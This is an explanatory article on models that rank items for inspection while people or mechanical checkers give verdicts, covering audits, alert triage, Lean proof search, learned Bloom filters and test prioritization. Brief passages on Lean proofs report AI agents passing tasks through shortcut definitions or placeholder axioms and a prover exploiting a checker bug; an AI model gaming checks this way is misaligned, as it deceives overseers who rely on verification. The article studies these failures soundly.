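# Using learned models to prioritize inspection while people and verifiers give the verdict

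## What it means for a model to prioritize without ruling

Many organizations don't have nearly enough people or machine time to check everything they need to. Tax agencies receive more returns than their auditors could open, and security teams receive more alerts than they could read. These organizations often fit a model to past cases, use it to score every new one, and have inspectors start with the highest scores. Prioritization means using the score to decide which items an inspector looks at first, more often or more closely. The inspector still gives the verdict, which is the final decision on an item, such as malicious or benign, or pass or fail. The inspector can be a person or a deterministic verifier, such as a proof checker, which applies fixed rules and always gives the same answer to the same input.

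Tax audits provide a complete example. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses models against fraud and noncompliance. In most cases, the model gives a risk score or recommends an audit, and an IRS official reviews the output and decides whether to go ahead. The approach predates the current models. The agency's manual pages on the *Discriminant Function (DIF) System* (2006) describe scoring each return by adding up points for individual items, applying a cutoff, and manually screening the returns with the highest totals.

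The returns are the stream, the model is the scorer, and sorting the returns by score produces an ordering, or queue. The inspection budget is the number of items, or hours of work, that the inspectors can handle in a period. At the IRS this budget is small. In fiscal year 2025 the agency processed 271.4 million returns and other forms and closed 497,621 audits, fewer than two per thousand forms. The comparison is loose, since an audit closed in one year can concern a return from an earlier one. The default disposition is what happens to an item that nobody inspects, and it is easy to forget because it takes effect without anyone acting. For example, a tax return that nobody audits generally stands as filed.

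A ranking is useful only if there are inspectors to act on it. Money (2026), citing the Taxpayer Advocate Service, reports that the IRS opened 205,000 audits in fiscal 2025, down from 335,000 the year before. One IRS official told GAO that the agency might never deploy a model for prioritizing returns, because the program might have no staff left to do the audits.

Prioritizing also requires less of a model than giving a verdict. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, formalize the case of a language model whose answers may go to review before release. When only a fixed number of answers can be reviewed, the system picks the most suspicious ones. Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't change which answers it picks, so the scores need not be accurate probabilities.

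Whoever sets up the queue must also choose what to sort it by, and suspicion alone may be the wrong criterion. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two queues over 720 answers, half of them wrong, when only a fifth could be reviewed. One queue ranked answers by estimated risk, and the other also weighed how easily a reviewer could repair the error and how much it mattered. Both caught almost the same share of wrong answers, but the share still wrong after repair was 88% with the first queue and 72% with the second. The study used fixed rules to simulate human repairs, so the size of the gap may differ with real reviewers.

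### Rare bad items, scarce inspectors

Why not let the model give the verdict and be done with it? Much of the answer is arithmetic, and Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, set it out with a medical example. A disease affects 1 person in 10,000. A test gives the right answer 99% of the time, for the sick and the healthy alike. Among 10,000 people it will almost certainly flag the one who is sick, and it will also flag about 100 who are healthy. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a person with a positive result is sick is

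(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. The test is good. There are just so many healthy people that 1% of them swamps the one true case.

Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both and wrongly flags only one harmless event in a thousand still raises about 100 false alarms a day, so about 2% of its alarms are real. He suspected that a security officer would soon ignore all the alarms, though his evidence came from studies of power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

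Later measurements support the arithmetic. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed four years of network alerts at an American supercomputing institute's security operations center (SOC), the team that investigates possible attacks on its computers. Between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts arrived each day, and about 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. About 49% correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate business explanation, and at least 27% came from attacks that failed, so most of the alerts unconnected to a successful attack were not mistakes in the ordinary sense.

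The center had nine people. *SherAgent* (2026), in a user study at a different organization, puts the time an analyst needs for one high-severity alert at 10 to 20 minutes. At that pace, nine analysts who did nothing else for eight hours would get through 216 to 432 alerts, less than 2% of the stream even at the low end of the stream's range. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two figures come from different organizations and the center's software blocks some traffic automatically, but no plausible correction would let the analysts get through the whole stream.

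### Ten thousand items, twenty of them bad

Suppose 10,000 items arrive, 20 of them are bad, and an inspector who never errs can examine 500. If the inspector picks the 500 at random, the expected number of bad items among them is 500 × 20 / 10,000 = 1. If the inspector instead examines the 500 items a model ranks highest, and 16 of the 20 bad items are among them, the *recall at budget*, the share of all bad items inspected within the budget, is 16/20, or 80%, compared with an expected 5% for random choice.

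The same 500 flags would be very poor verdicts, but they are a good guide to what to inspect first. Because 484 of the flagged items are good, an organization that treated every flag as a verdict would be wrong about 97 times in 100. Yet the ranker flagged fewer than 5% of the 9,980 good items, and bad items are 16 times as common among the flagged items as in the whole stream.

Below the cutoff lie 9,500 items, four of them bad. Gulati and Wunder call the share of bad items in this remainder the residual risk, and prove that it equals

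base rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − fraction inspected).

The residual risk, meaning the share of uninspected items that are bad, is 0.002 × 0.2 / 0.95 = 4/9,500, or about 1 in 2,375. Under random choice it would be 19/9,500, or 1 in 500, which is the base rate. Residual risk is low whenever bad items are rare, even with a worthless ranker, so readers can learn little about the ranker from it unless recall is reported too. The two numbers are not separate evidence, because each can be calculated from the other when the base rate and budget are known.

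Recall also cannot reach 100% when bad items outnumber inspections. The test by Park and colleagues had 360 wrong answers and room for 144 reviews, so any ranking would leave at least 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed.

A more familiar measure of a ranker is the AUROC, the chance that the ranker places a randomly drawn bad item above a randomly drawn good one. Gulati and Wunder show that, for a given base rate, the AUROC rises and falls with recall averaged over every inspection budget from 0% to 100%. It can therefore mislead a team that can inspect only 5% of items, because recall at an 80% budget counts as much as recall at 5%. In one of their tests, on grade-school mathematics problems, two scorers were indistinguishable by AUROC, but one caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors at a 5% budget.

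### Reordering, cutoff and auto-closing

What the four missed items cost depends on what happens after the 500th inspection. People use the same words for three quite different arrangements.

In *reordering*, the inspector eventually examines everything, and the score changes only the sequence. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) reports that Chicago's health department uses a model this way to schedule routine restaurant inspections. Likely violators are inspected earlier, and no restaurant gets more or fewer visits. US device law has a category for radiology software that works the same way. Under the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, the software "does not remove cases from a reading queue".

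If the inspector in the example checks 500 items a day and nothing new arrives, the batch takes 20 days. The inspector finds the 16 bad items at the top on the first day and the other four during the next 19. If the scorer has no information about those four, they are equally likely to be anywhere in the remainder, and the inspector reaches them on average half a day later than in a random order. If the scorer wrongly rates them as the safest items, they come up last, on day 20. Ranking a bad item low therefore delays its discovery, which may do little harm if the item is a paperwork error but may account for all the harm if it is a brain bleed.

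Prioritizing inspections also only helps inspectors find problems sooner, and that gain is hard to confirm. In the city's simulation, inspectors following the Chicago model's order found restaurants with critical violations 7.4 days earlier on average, though they reached some of them later. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that if inspectors were catching problems sooner, visits prompted by complaints should not turn up more violations than before. Both complaint visits and routine visits turned up more. Stricter inspectors or a changing mix of restaurants could explain the increase, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had helped.

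Ranking affects only the order of inspection as long as inspectors keep up with incoming items. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes the ranker that Microsoft supplies to security operations centers, which orders incidents and leaves the decision on each to analysts. The paper cites earlier work in which large organizations faced up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them. Analysts may have read some of those unresolved incidents, but if they never finish the queue, there is a point below which incidents go unread, even if nobody chose it.

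With a *cutoff*, inspection stops when the budget runs out, and every uninspected item gets the default outcome. If the default is to pass, the four bad items pass, and waiting will not reveal them. If the default is to hold, the four do no harm, but 9,496 good items are held too, and a tax agency could hardly operate that way.

*Auto-closing* means that the model dismisses items without inspection, and a dismissal is a verdict. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes filtering, which assigns each alert to "pass" or "suppress", from prioritization, which orders alerts to make the most of the analysts' time. Because a suppressed attack can do far more harm than a wasted quarter of an hour, the paper puts the tolerable share of malicious alerts suppressed in production at typically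 under 2%. The ranker in the example finds 16 times as many bad items as chance does, but if it were used as a filter at the same cutoff, it would suppress 4 of 20, or 20%, which is ten times that limit.

If the model closes those 9,500 items, the same four get through, and the immediate damage is the same as under a cutoff. But an item below a cutoff stays open, so an inspector can still get to it if there is spare time or new evidence. Microsoft's system, for example, rescores an incident whenever another alert joins it. A closed item is marked "benign" and leaves the queue. The inspection budget also no longer limits how much of the work the model does, so managers who trust it can let it close 9,900 items and have the inspector check only 100.

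The word "triage" is used both for prioritizing and for ruling. It ordinarily means sorting incoming items by urgency or suspicion before anyone examines them in full. The FDA's *Product Classification*, the American regulator's list of device types, uses it this way for software that moves urgent scans forward. Freitas and colleagues use it to mean deciding whether an incident is a true or a false positive, which their ranker does not do. In machine learning, *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) and *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) apply the word to a model that does more than prioritize, because it rules on some cases itself and leaves the others to human experts. That can be a sensible design, as the 2019 paper found an algorithm that made no errors on roughly 40% of its cases.

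None of the three arrangements can help with a bad item that never enters the stream. Yang and colleagues could compare 11 successful attacks with the alert logs, and the network alerts could not have revealed four of them. Maintainers can also deliberately shrink the stream by narrowing the rule that generates alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) distinguishes this permanent change from triage of the alerts. Recall at budget does not count items lost in either way.

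### What soundness leaves open

*Soundness* means that every positive verdict is correct, provided the inspector is correct. In the example, a positive verdict is a finding that an item is bad. All 16 such findings are correct, and they would still be correct if the scores were random. A poor ranking wastes the budget, but it cannot make the inspector judge a good item bad. Separating the score from the verdict is attractive mainly because it requires no trust in the model.

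Using a model only to prioritize inspections still requires trust in the inspector. Chicago sorted its food inspectors into six groups, and the share of visits that found a critical violation ranged from 2.4% in one group to 40.6% in another. The gap could come from differences between the restaurants or between the inspectors, and Kannan and colleagues could not rule out a mixture of both.

Soundness also covers only positive verdicts, so it still holds when inspection stops at a cutoff. It holds even when the model closes items automatically, provided that the model only dismisses items and never gives a positive verdict. The four missed items reduce only recall and do not violate soundness. How much a miss matters depends on how uninspected items are treated by default. If a proof checker never reaches a candidate proof, the candidate stays unproved and nobody relies on it, so a miss loses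 at most a theorem. If unread alerts are treated as harmless, a miss can leave a break-in undetected.

There is a decent case that a model still only prioritizes when uninspected items pass. Nobody ruled on the 9,500 uninspected items. The budget didn't cover inspecting them, and without the model just as many would have gone uninspected, with 19 bad items among them instead of four.

But the budget sets only how many items go uninspected, and the score determines which ones. Analysts can re-sort Microsoft's queue, yet they kept its order in 97.4% of the sessions that Freitas and colleagues examined. If items were chosen at random, every bad item would have a 5% chance of being inspected. Under the ranking, 16 of them are certain to be inspected and four have no chance, unless someone also inspects a few items at random. For those four, a low score has the same effect as a verdict clearing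 them. Whether it amounts to such a verdict depends on the system around the model, above all on what happens by default to uninspected items and on whether anything besides the score can lead to an inspection.

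## Learned search with a mechanical checker

A poor ranking does the least harm when a program with fixed rules does the inspection and uninspected items stay unapproved. Proof search meets both conditions because a model suggests the steps and a checker accepts or rejects the finished proof.

### How a model guides a proof search

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs as code. A user states a theorem, which becomes the first goal, and then applies *tactics*, small programs that turn a goal into simpler ones. When no goals remain, a part of Lean called the *kernel* checks the complete proof against the rules of logic. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust the rest of the software, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces.

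The hard part is choosing tactics, since there is no end of them to try. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe, leaves the suggestions to a neural network. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, built a smaller open system along the same lines. It works like this:

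1. The search picks a state of the proof to work on, beginning with the theorem itself.
2. The model suggests tactics for that state, each with a probability, and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need.
3. Lean runs the suggested tactics. Those that fail drop out, and each one that works leads to a new state.
4. If a tactic splits a goal into several, the search has to solve them all, and it takes the estimate for the hardest one as the estimate for the group.
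5. The search updates its estimates for the earlier states and picks again.

The model's influence lies mostly in which branch comes next. With slightly simplified notation, the search takes the branch with the highest value of

γ^(d − 1) + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where d is the estimated number of tactics needed along that branch, P is the probability the model gave the tactic, N counts visits to the current state and n counts visits to the branch. The constant γ lies between 0 and 1, so the first term favors branches that look nearly finished. The second term, weighted by c, grows for branches that the search has neglected.

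Suppose γ is 0.9, c is 1, and the model wrongly gives a dead end a probability of 0.6 and an estimate of two tactics, while it gives the right branch a probability of 0.1 and an estimate of ten. If the search has tried the right branch once and spent all its other visits on the dead end, the scores after 100 visits are about 0.96 for the dead end and 0.89 for the right branch. The right branch overtakes the dead end after roughly 130 visits, nearly all of them wasted. The result can be worse if the model never suggests the right tactic, because then the branch doesn't exist and more visits won't find it.

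A bad guess can't get a false theorem accepted. Wang and colleagues don't rely on the search's own record of success, because a theorem marked as solved may still contain postponed obligations. Their system goes back to the original statement, replays the chosen tactics and submits the result to Lean's ordinary checks. The network's probabilities and estimates play no part in this replay or the checks, so even a network that produced only noise could do no more than waste the search budget.

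A failed search gives little information about whether a statement is true. AlphaProof's attempts end in a proof, a disproof or a timeout, and a timeout leaves the question open. When Hubert and colleagues raised the limit from 2 minutes to 12 hours of chip time per problem, the share of problems solved rose by more than 10 percentage points on two sets of competition problems. Further training on variants of each problem added another 15 points. The additional theorems had been provable all along, even though the shorter searches failed to prove them. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the final model proved about 195 of 244 competition problems, and pooling the results of successive versions brought the total to about 198. For an open problem, nobody can calculate a search's recall because nobody knows whether a proof exists.

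### The invariant subspace problem

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a five-page paper, with a proof in Lean, that settled the *invariant subspace problem*, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. In a complex space of finite dimension, every linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, an infinite-dimensional space that still has lengths and angles) likewise maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. An internal research version of Claude found a counterexample on November 14, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument.

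*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts earlier claimed proofs that failed. In January 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer to the problem was yes. A gap turned up within days, and they withdrew the proof. In 2023 Per Enflo posted another argument that the answer was yes, but the new theorem contradicts it.

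Outsiders can recheck a Lean proof without judging its author. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding the proof from its source files, after which three checkers accepted it. The auditors traced all 55,855 definitions and results on which the theorems depend and found no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. They also deliberately left out one of those axioms to make sure a checker would catch the error.

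The kernel confirms only that the statement written in Lean has a proof, not that the statement is the invariant subspace problem. According to Anthropic's own files, no machine checks that it matches the paper. Mathematicians have had counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class, since the 1980s, so a statement drafted a little too broadly would have had a valid proof but shown nothing new. The auditors unfolded every definition and found that the statement does concern Hilbert spaces. They also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the claim false, and the proof stopped compiling, as it should.

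Reading a theorem's statement takes far less work than reading its proof. In 2026 Anthropic also published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean for it in 11 days. The statement fits on one line, and a tool confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib, Lean's main community library.

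Someone still has to do the reading when no trusted version exists. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a swarm of AI agents that passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. In another case, auditors rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because those 19 used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. Software can catch the placeholder by listing a proof's axioms. A convenient definition is harder to catch because it breaks no rule of logic and can be found only by comparing it with the intended meaning.

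### Bounding the cost of a bad guess

The kernel prevents wrong answers from being accepted, but it doesn't limit wasted time. A separate theory addresses this, and *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) sets out its two main requirements: consistency, which means good performance when predictions are good, and robustness, which means bounded loss when they are bad. Both are defined using an algorithm's *competitive ratio*, which is its cost divided by the lowest possible cost if the whole input were known in advance. An algorithm is α-consistent if this ratio tends to α as the prediction error goes to zero, and β-robust if the ratio never exceeds β, however bad the prediction.

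The first example is a search through a sorted list. Ordinary binary search looks at the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats. For a list of a million entries, it needs at most 20 comparisons, since 2²⁰ is just over a million.

Suppose a model predicts that the target is at position 700,000, but it is at 700,010. The algorithm checks 700,000 and finds an entry that is too small. It then checks positions at doubling distances from the prediction, 700,002, 700,004, 700,008 and 700,016, and stops at the last because the entry there is too large. The target must be among the seven entries between the last two positions. Binary search checks 700,012 and then 700,010, where it finds the target after seven comparisons in total.

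If the model instead predicts position 1 and the target is at 900,000, the jumps take 20 comparisons before the next one would overshoot the end of the list. Binary search on what remains takes up to 19 more, for a total of at most 39, about twice as many as ordinary binary search. If η is the distance between the predicted and true positions, the search takes about 2 log₂ η comparisons, plus a few for overhead. In a list of a million, it therefore matches ordinary binary search when the prediction is off by about 1,000 places.

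The answer is right in both cases, because the algorithm compares the target with real entries and uses the prediction only to decide where to begin. It is also right when the target is missing, because finding two neighboring entries on either side of where the target would be shows that it isn't in the list. Proof search has no similar point at which it can stop and conclude that no proof exists.

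The logarithmic bound does not hold for every kind of search. In *Tree Search With Predictions*, Dinitz and Dong (2026) studied search through a tree, where each query tells the algorithm which neighboring node lies on the way to the target. They proved that no algorithm can keep the expected number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the prediction error on every tree. In a fully branching tree, many endpoints are about equally far from the predicted one, so knowing how far off the prediction is still leaves many possible targets.

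In this setting, the guided method can be made robust by running the ordinary method alongside it and stopping when either finishes. The total work is at most about twice that of the faster method. A prover could split its effort in the same way between the model's order and a fixed one. This requires a checker that recognizes a correct answer whichever search finds it.

A bad prediction does more harm when the decision based on it can't be undone. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii use the example of a skier who can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $b, without knowing how long the season will last. A skier who trusts a forecast of a short season may keep renting indefinitely. To limit this loss, the skier picks a number λ between 0 and 1, then buys on day λb if the forecast favors buying and on day b/λ otherwise. With a perfect forecast, the skier pays at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible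 cost, and with any forecast, at most 1 + 1/λ times. At λ = 1 both limits are 2. At λ = 0.5 they are 1.5 and 3, so a smaller λ lets the skier gain more from a good forecast but risks a larger loss from a bad one. An inspector with a fixed number of hours is closer to the skier than to the sorted list, because hours spent on the wrong items can't be recovered.

### A filter that stores the model's misses

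The learned Bloom filter goes further and guarantees that a bad model never causes a miss. An ordinary Bloom filter is a compact way to test whether an item belongs to a set. It starts as a row of m bits, all 0. To store an item, the software runs k hash functions on it, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets those bits to 1. To look an item up, it checks the same k positions. If any bit is 0, the item is definitely not in the set. If all are 1, the item probably is, though other items may have set those bits. With n stored items, the chance of such a false positive is about

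(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

A blocklist of a million web addresses that uses 10 bits per address and seven hash functions takes up 1.25 megabytes and wrongly flags about 0.8% of addresses not on the list.

In the learned version, a model scores each address first. If the score reaches a threshold, the filter answers "on the list". Every other address goes to a backup Bloom filter. *Cascaded Learned Bloom Filter for Optimizing Model-Filter Size Balance and Fast Rejection* (2025) explains that this backup holds exactly the listed addresses that the model scores below the threshold. If the model recognizes half the list, the backup needs only half the memory. The design is then worthwhile if the model fits into less than the other half and rarely flags addresses that aren't listed. If the model is useless, the backup has to be large, but the filter still finds every listed address.

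This works because the builder can run the model over the whole list in advance and record every miss. The guarantee holds only while the list and the model stay fixed, so anyone who retrains the model must also rebuild the backup. A security team could not build such a backup for attacks it hasn't discovered yet.

The guarantee also doesn't cover unlisted addresses. If the model gives one a high score, nothing checks it, so the model's score is the verdict. Builders use test queries to estimate how often this will happen, but *How to Train Your Filter* (2026) found that the rate can shift substantially when later queries differ from the test ones.

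### Vulnerabilities that come with a test

Software flaws suit the same division of labor because many can be checked mechanically, by running an input that makes the program crash or do something it should never do. A post on kirancodes.me describes a 2026 example in which a fuzzer, a program that tests other software with many altered inputs, found a memory overflow in Lean's runtime while testing a ZIP library with formal proofs of correctness. A crafted 156-byte file triggers the overflow, and anyone can reproduce it with a five-line program. The fuzzer also found that a bad size field could make the library's own archive reader stop working, and the proofs covered neither flaw.

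AI models helped people find six flaws in Lean between July and September 2026. For five of them, the test was a *proof of False*. Any theorem follows from such a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts one is clearly faulty. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits one discovery to Patrick Hulin, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three more that an OpenAI researcher reported using the company's internal models. The sixth flaw was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying check marks beside a proof that makes no sense.

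People can act quickly on such a test, as they did with the remaining flaw. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. Lean accepted it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the flaw. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

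When there is no test, someone has to read the work, as mathematicians have long done. A prize offered in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem drew 621 wrong proofs in the first year. Several mathematicians spent two months on Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof before a question from one of them exposed a critical gap. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize the theorem, told Anthropic that checking mathematics from language models is "typically an extremely costly human-led process".

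The same arithmetic applies to software maintainers. Suppose a project receives 100 plausible AI-written reports, five of them real, and each takes two hours to read. The maintainers spend 200 hours, 190 of them on false reports. If the project requires a working test with each report, a machine can run all 100 tests and the maintainers read only the handful of reports whose tests succeed. But reports of real flaws for which the finder couldn't construct a test go unread unless the maintainers keep a slower queue for them.

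A search that finds no crash doesn't show that the program is safe. The flaw Trail of Bits found was in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A crash test also checks only for crashes, so a program that sends data to the wrong person without crashing would pass.

### Faults in the checker

These episodes also show that the checker in proof search can be wrong. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that automated checking only moves trust from the proof's author to a large body of software. The paper wrongly counts the model's own reasoning among the things that must be trusted, since the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of where it came from. Its argument about the checkers is stronger, because Kumar's false disproof passed both Lean's kernel and an older version of nanoda, an independently written checker.

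*The Industrialization of Noise* attributes this to blind spots that the two programs share. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, gives a different account in a postmortem excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel had failed to check one part of a definition. Nanoda checked that part but had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the report. The proof had to exploit both bugs, so an up-to-date second checker would have stopped it.

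The September release notes strengthen the critics' case. One of the three flaws let the same bogus proof past both Lean and nanoda. The third checker, lean4lean, probably didn't have that flaw, but it had the July one because its developers had copied that part of the official design. So agreement among the three checkers is weaker evidence than three independent verdicts would be, but much stronger than a single verdict. The auditors of the invariant subspace proof used all three, on a version of Lean released after these fixes.

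Even with a flawless kernel, a proof is only as reliable as the theory in which it is written, as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out. A proved claim such as "this program never violates its safety rule" is true if the theory contains no contradiction. If the claim were false, some specific run would violate the rule. A calculation within the theory would confirm that run, so the theory would prove both the claim and its opposite. Lean cannot prove its own theory free of contradiction, so this assumption has to rest on something other than the checker.

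In practice, the more pressing worry is a proposer that searches for faults in the checker. All three September flaws required a deliberately constructed input, which an ordinary wrong guess is very unlikely to match. But training can unintentionally teach a model to exploit bugs, because it rewards any proof the checker accepts. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found at least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese open model, that relied on a bug in which a tactic reported success although the kernel had checked no theorem. The paper recommends using patched versions of Lean, listing every axiom a proof uses, and applying the strictest available checks in both training and the final test.

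## Ordering and selecting software tests

Software tests are mechanical checks too, but the default is usually the opposite of that in proof search. A theorem that the checker never reaches stays unproved, whereas a code change generally goes ahead if none of the tests that ran failed, so a fault gets in if the team skips the only test that would have caught it.

### Why large suites can't run on every change

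*Regression testing* means rerunning existing tests after a code change to check whether it broke anything that used to work. Under *continuous integration*, developers merge small changes into a shared codebase many times a day, and each change automatically triggers a test run.

Running the full test suite on every change works well while the tests take a few minutes. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov et al., 2025) describes a mobile app at T-Technologies whose full suite takes 202 minutes. The company's largest code repositories receive up to 100 changes a day. Running a suite that long on 100 changes would take 337 hours, so the company would need about 14 test setups working around the clock.

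Adding machines speeds up testing only up to a point. SAP HANA is a database system with more than 36 million lines of code, and according to *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026), SAP tests it in parallel on over 1,000 servers. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) reports that these tests produced more than 800 million results in July 2022. Developers still often wait several hours for the tests SAP runs before accepting a change.

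When Google launched its central testing platform in 2009, it tried to run all affected tests on every change. By 2012 it was running low on machines (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025, *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*). The platform now waits for spare capacity and tests many changes together, and a newly broken test takes one to two hours to show up.

Teams can run every test in an order meant to reveal failures early (*test prioritization*), or run some tests and skip the rest (*test selection*). The same ranking can be used for both, with selection adding a cutoff. Prioritization saves developers time because they can start on a fix at the first failure, but it saves machine time only if the run stops early.

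### Measuring an order

Researchers usually score an order by its *average percentage of faults detected*, or APFD:

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ) / (nm) + 1 / (2n),

where n is the number of tests, m is the number of faults, and TFᵢ is the position of the first test that exposes fault i.

Suppose there are 10 tests and two faults. If the tests that first expose the faults run second and fifth, the score is 1 − 7/20 + 1/20 = 0.70. If they run first and second, it is 1 − 3/20 + 1/20 = 0.90. Both orders expose the same two faults, but the second order exposes them sooner. A random order averages 0.5 whatever the size of the suite. In a large suite, a score of 0.8 means that the faults turn up on average about a fifth of the way through.

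APFD depends on the positions of failing tests in the order, but not on how long tests take to run. Suppose the two failing tests in the example take 1 minute and 60 minutes. APFD is 0.90 whichever of them runs first, but developers see their first failure after 1 minute if the shorter test goes first and after an hour if the longer one does. A variant called APFDc corrects for this by measuring elapsed test time.

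The scores also depend on what counts as a fault. Researchers rarely know which failures share a cause, so most treat every failing test as a separate fault. A single mistake that breaks 50 tests then counts 50 times, and a ranker that handles large breakages well can get a high score while missing many small ones.

### How a model learns to rank tests

Learned rankers mostly use facts about a test's history and the current change. Son, An and colleagues used 25 such features to rank tests for SAP HANA in *Evaluating Machine Learning-Based Test Case Prioritization in the Real World* (2025). Twenty-three describe the test's history, such as how recently it failed, how often its result flipped, and how long it takes to run. The other two measure how closely the changed files' names resemble the test's name and what share of the changed lines the test executes.

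In supervised learning, each training example describes one test at the time of one past change, labeled by whether the test failed. The usual model is *gradient boosting*, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Some versions estimate each test's chance of failing. Others train on pairs of tests from the same run and learn which should run first. When a new change arrives, the program scores every test and sorts the list.

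In reinforcement learning, a program orders the tests, observes the results, and receives a larger reward the closer its order was to the ideal one. It can update after each run instead of retraining from scratch. Spieker, Gotlieb, Marijan and Mossige published RETECS, an early system of this kind, in 2017.

In a later comparison, Plyusnin and colleagues report that RETECS scored an APFD of 0.50 on a public industrial dataset with 2,086 tests, which is what a random order would average, while their own supervised model scored 0.67. On a second dataset, from Google, both scored 0.99, too close to the maximum to show a difference between them.

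Reinforcement learning also did poorly at SAP. Son and colleagues tried 28 setups, and 22 scored below 0.5. The best, which compared tests two at a time and swapped them where necessary, reached 0.750. Gradient boosting reached 0.815 and trained in about a second, while the best reinforcement learner took nearly nine minutes.

Researchers don't agree on which supervised method is best. In earlier work that Son and colleagues summarize, one team got its best results from a random forest, which averages many decision trees. At SAP, a random forest scored 0.459, worse than chance.

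### Learned rankings against simple rules

Beating a random order is easy, so a team deciding whether to maintain a model needs to know whether it also beats a rule an engineer could write in an afternoon, such as running recently failed tests first.

Son and colleagues compared their models with five simple rules on 662 failed test runs from April to December 2023, involving 647 tests. Running the longest tests first had the highest APFD of the five rules, at 0.747, which was statistically indistinguishable from the best reinforcement learner's score. Gradient boosting did better than this rule. Part of the rule's success may come from the metric, since APFD doesn't penalize slow tests.

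The model also did worse than a simple rule on one measure. Son and colleagues averaged 1 divided by the position of the first failing test, so that early first failures count heavily. Sorting tests by the share of changed lines they execute scored 0.198, and gradient boosting scored 0.133. These averages correspond to a first failure at about positions 5 and 8, so a developer who stops at the first failure might prefer the simple rule. The study did not evaluate running recently failed tests first.

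Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, compared a model trained on past failures with running recently failed tests first. They used three projects with between about 2,500 and 17,400 tests each: BMW's autonomous-driving software, the code-analysis tool Teamscale and the development platform GitLab. They trained on earlier runs, evaluated on later ones, and reran failures to remove false ones. The model scored 0.96, 0.93 and 0.98 on the three projects, while running recently failed tests first scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.85.

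The results were less favorable to learning on nine large open-source projects of the Apache Software Foundation, whose full test suites take from 15 minutes to 26 hours. *DANTE* (Reale, Di Nitto and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on these projects by APFDc. A rule that favors tests with many past failures and short running times had a median score of 0.82. The learned ranker scored 0.80, even though the researchers retrained it for every build. A rule based on the latest failure scored 0.77.

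The following table compares the best learned ranker in each case with the best simple rule. The last row gives median APFDc, and the others give APFD.

| Source | Software | Learned ranker | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | SAP HANA | 0.815 | 0.747 (longest tests first) |
| Jungwirth and colleagues | BMW | 0.96 | 0.83 (test text most similar to changed code) |
| Jungwirth and colleagues | Teamscale | 0.93 | 0.86 (test text most similar to changed code) |
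| Jungwirth and colleagues | GitLab | 0.98 | 0.85 (recent failures first) |
| Reale and colleagues | Nine Apache projects | 0.80 | 0.82 (most failures, adjusted for running time) |

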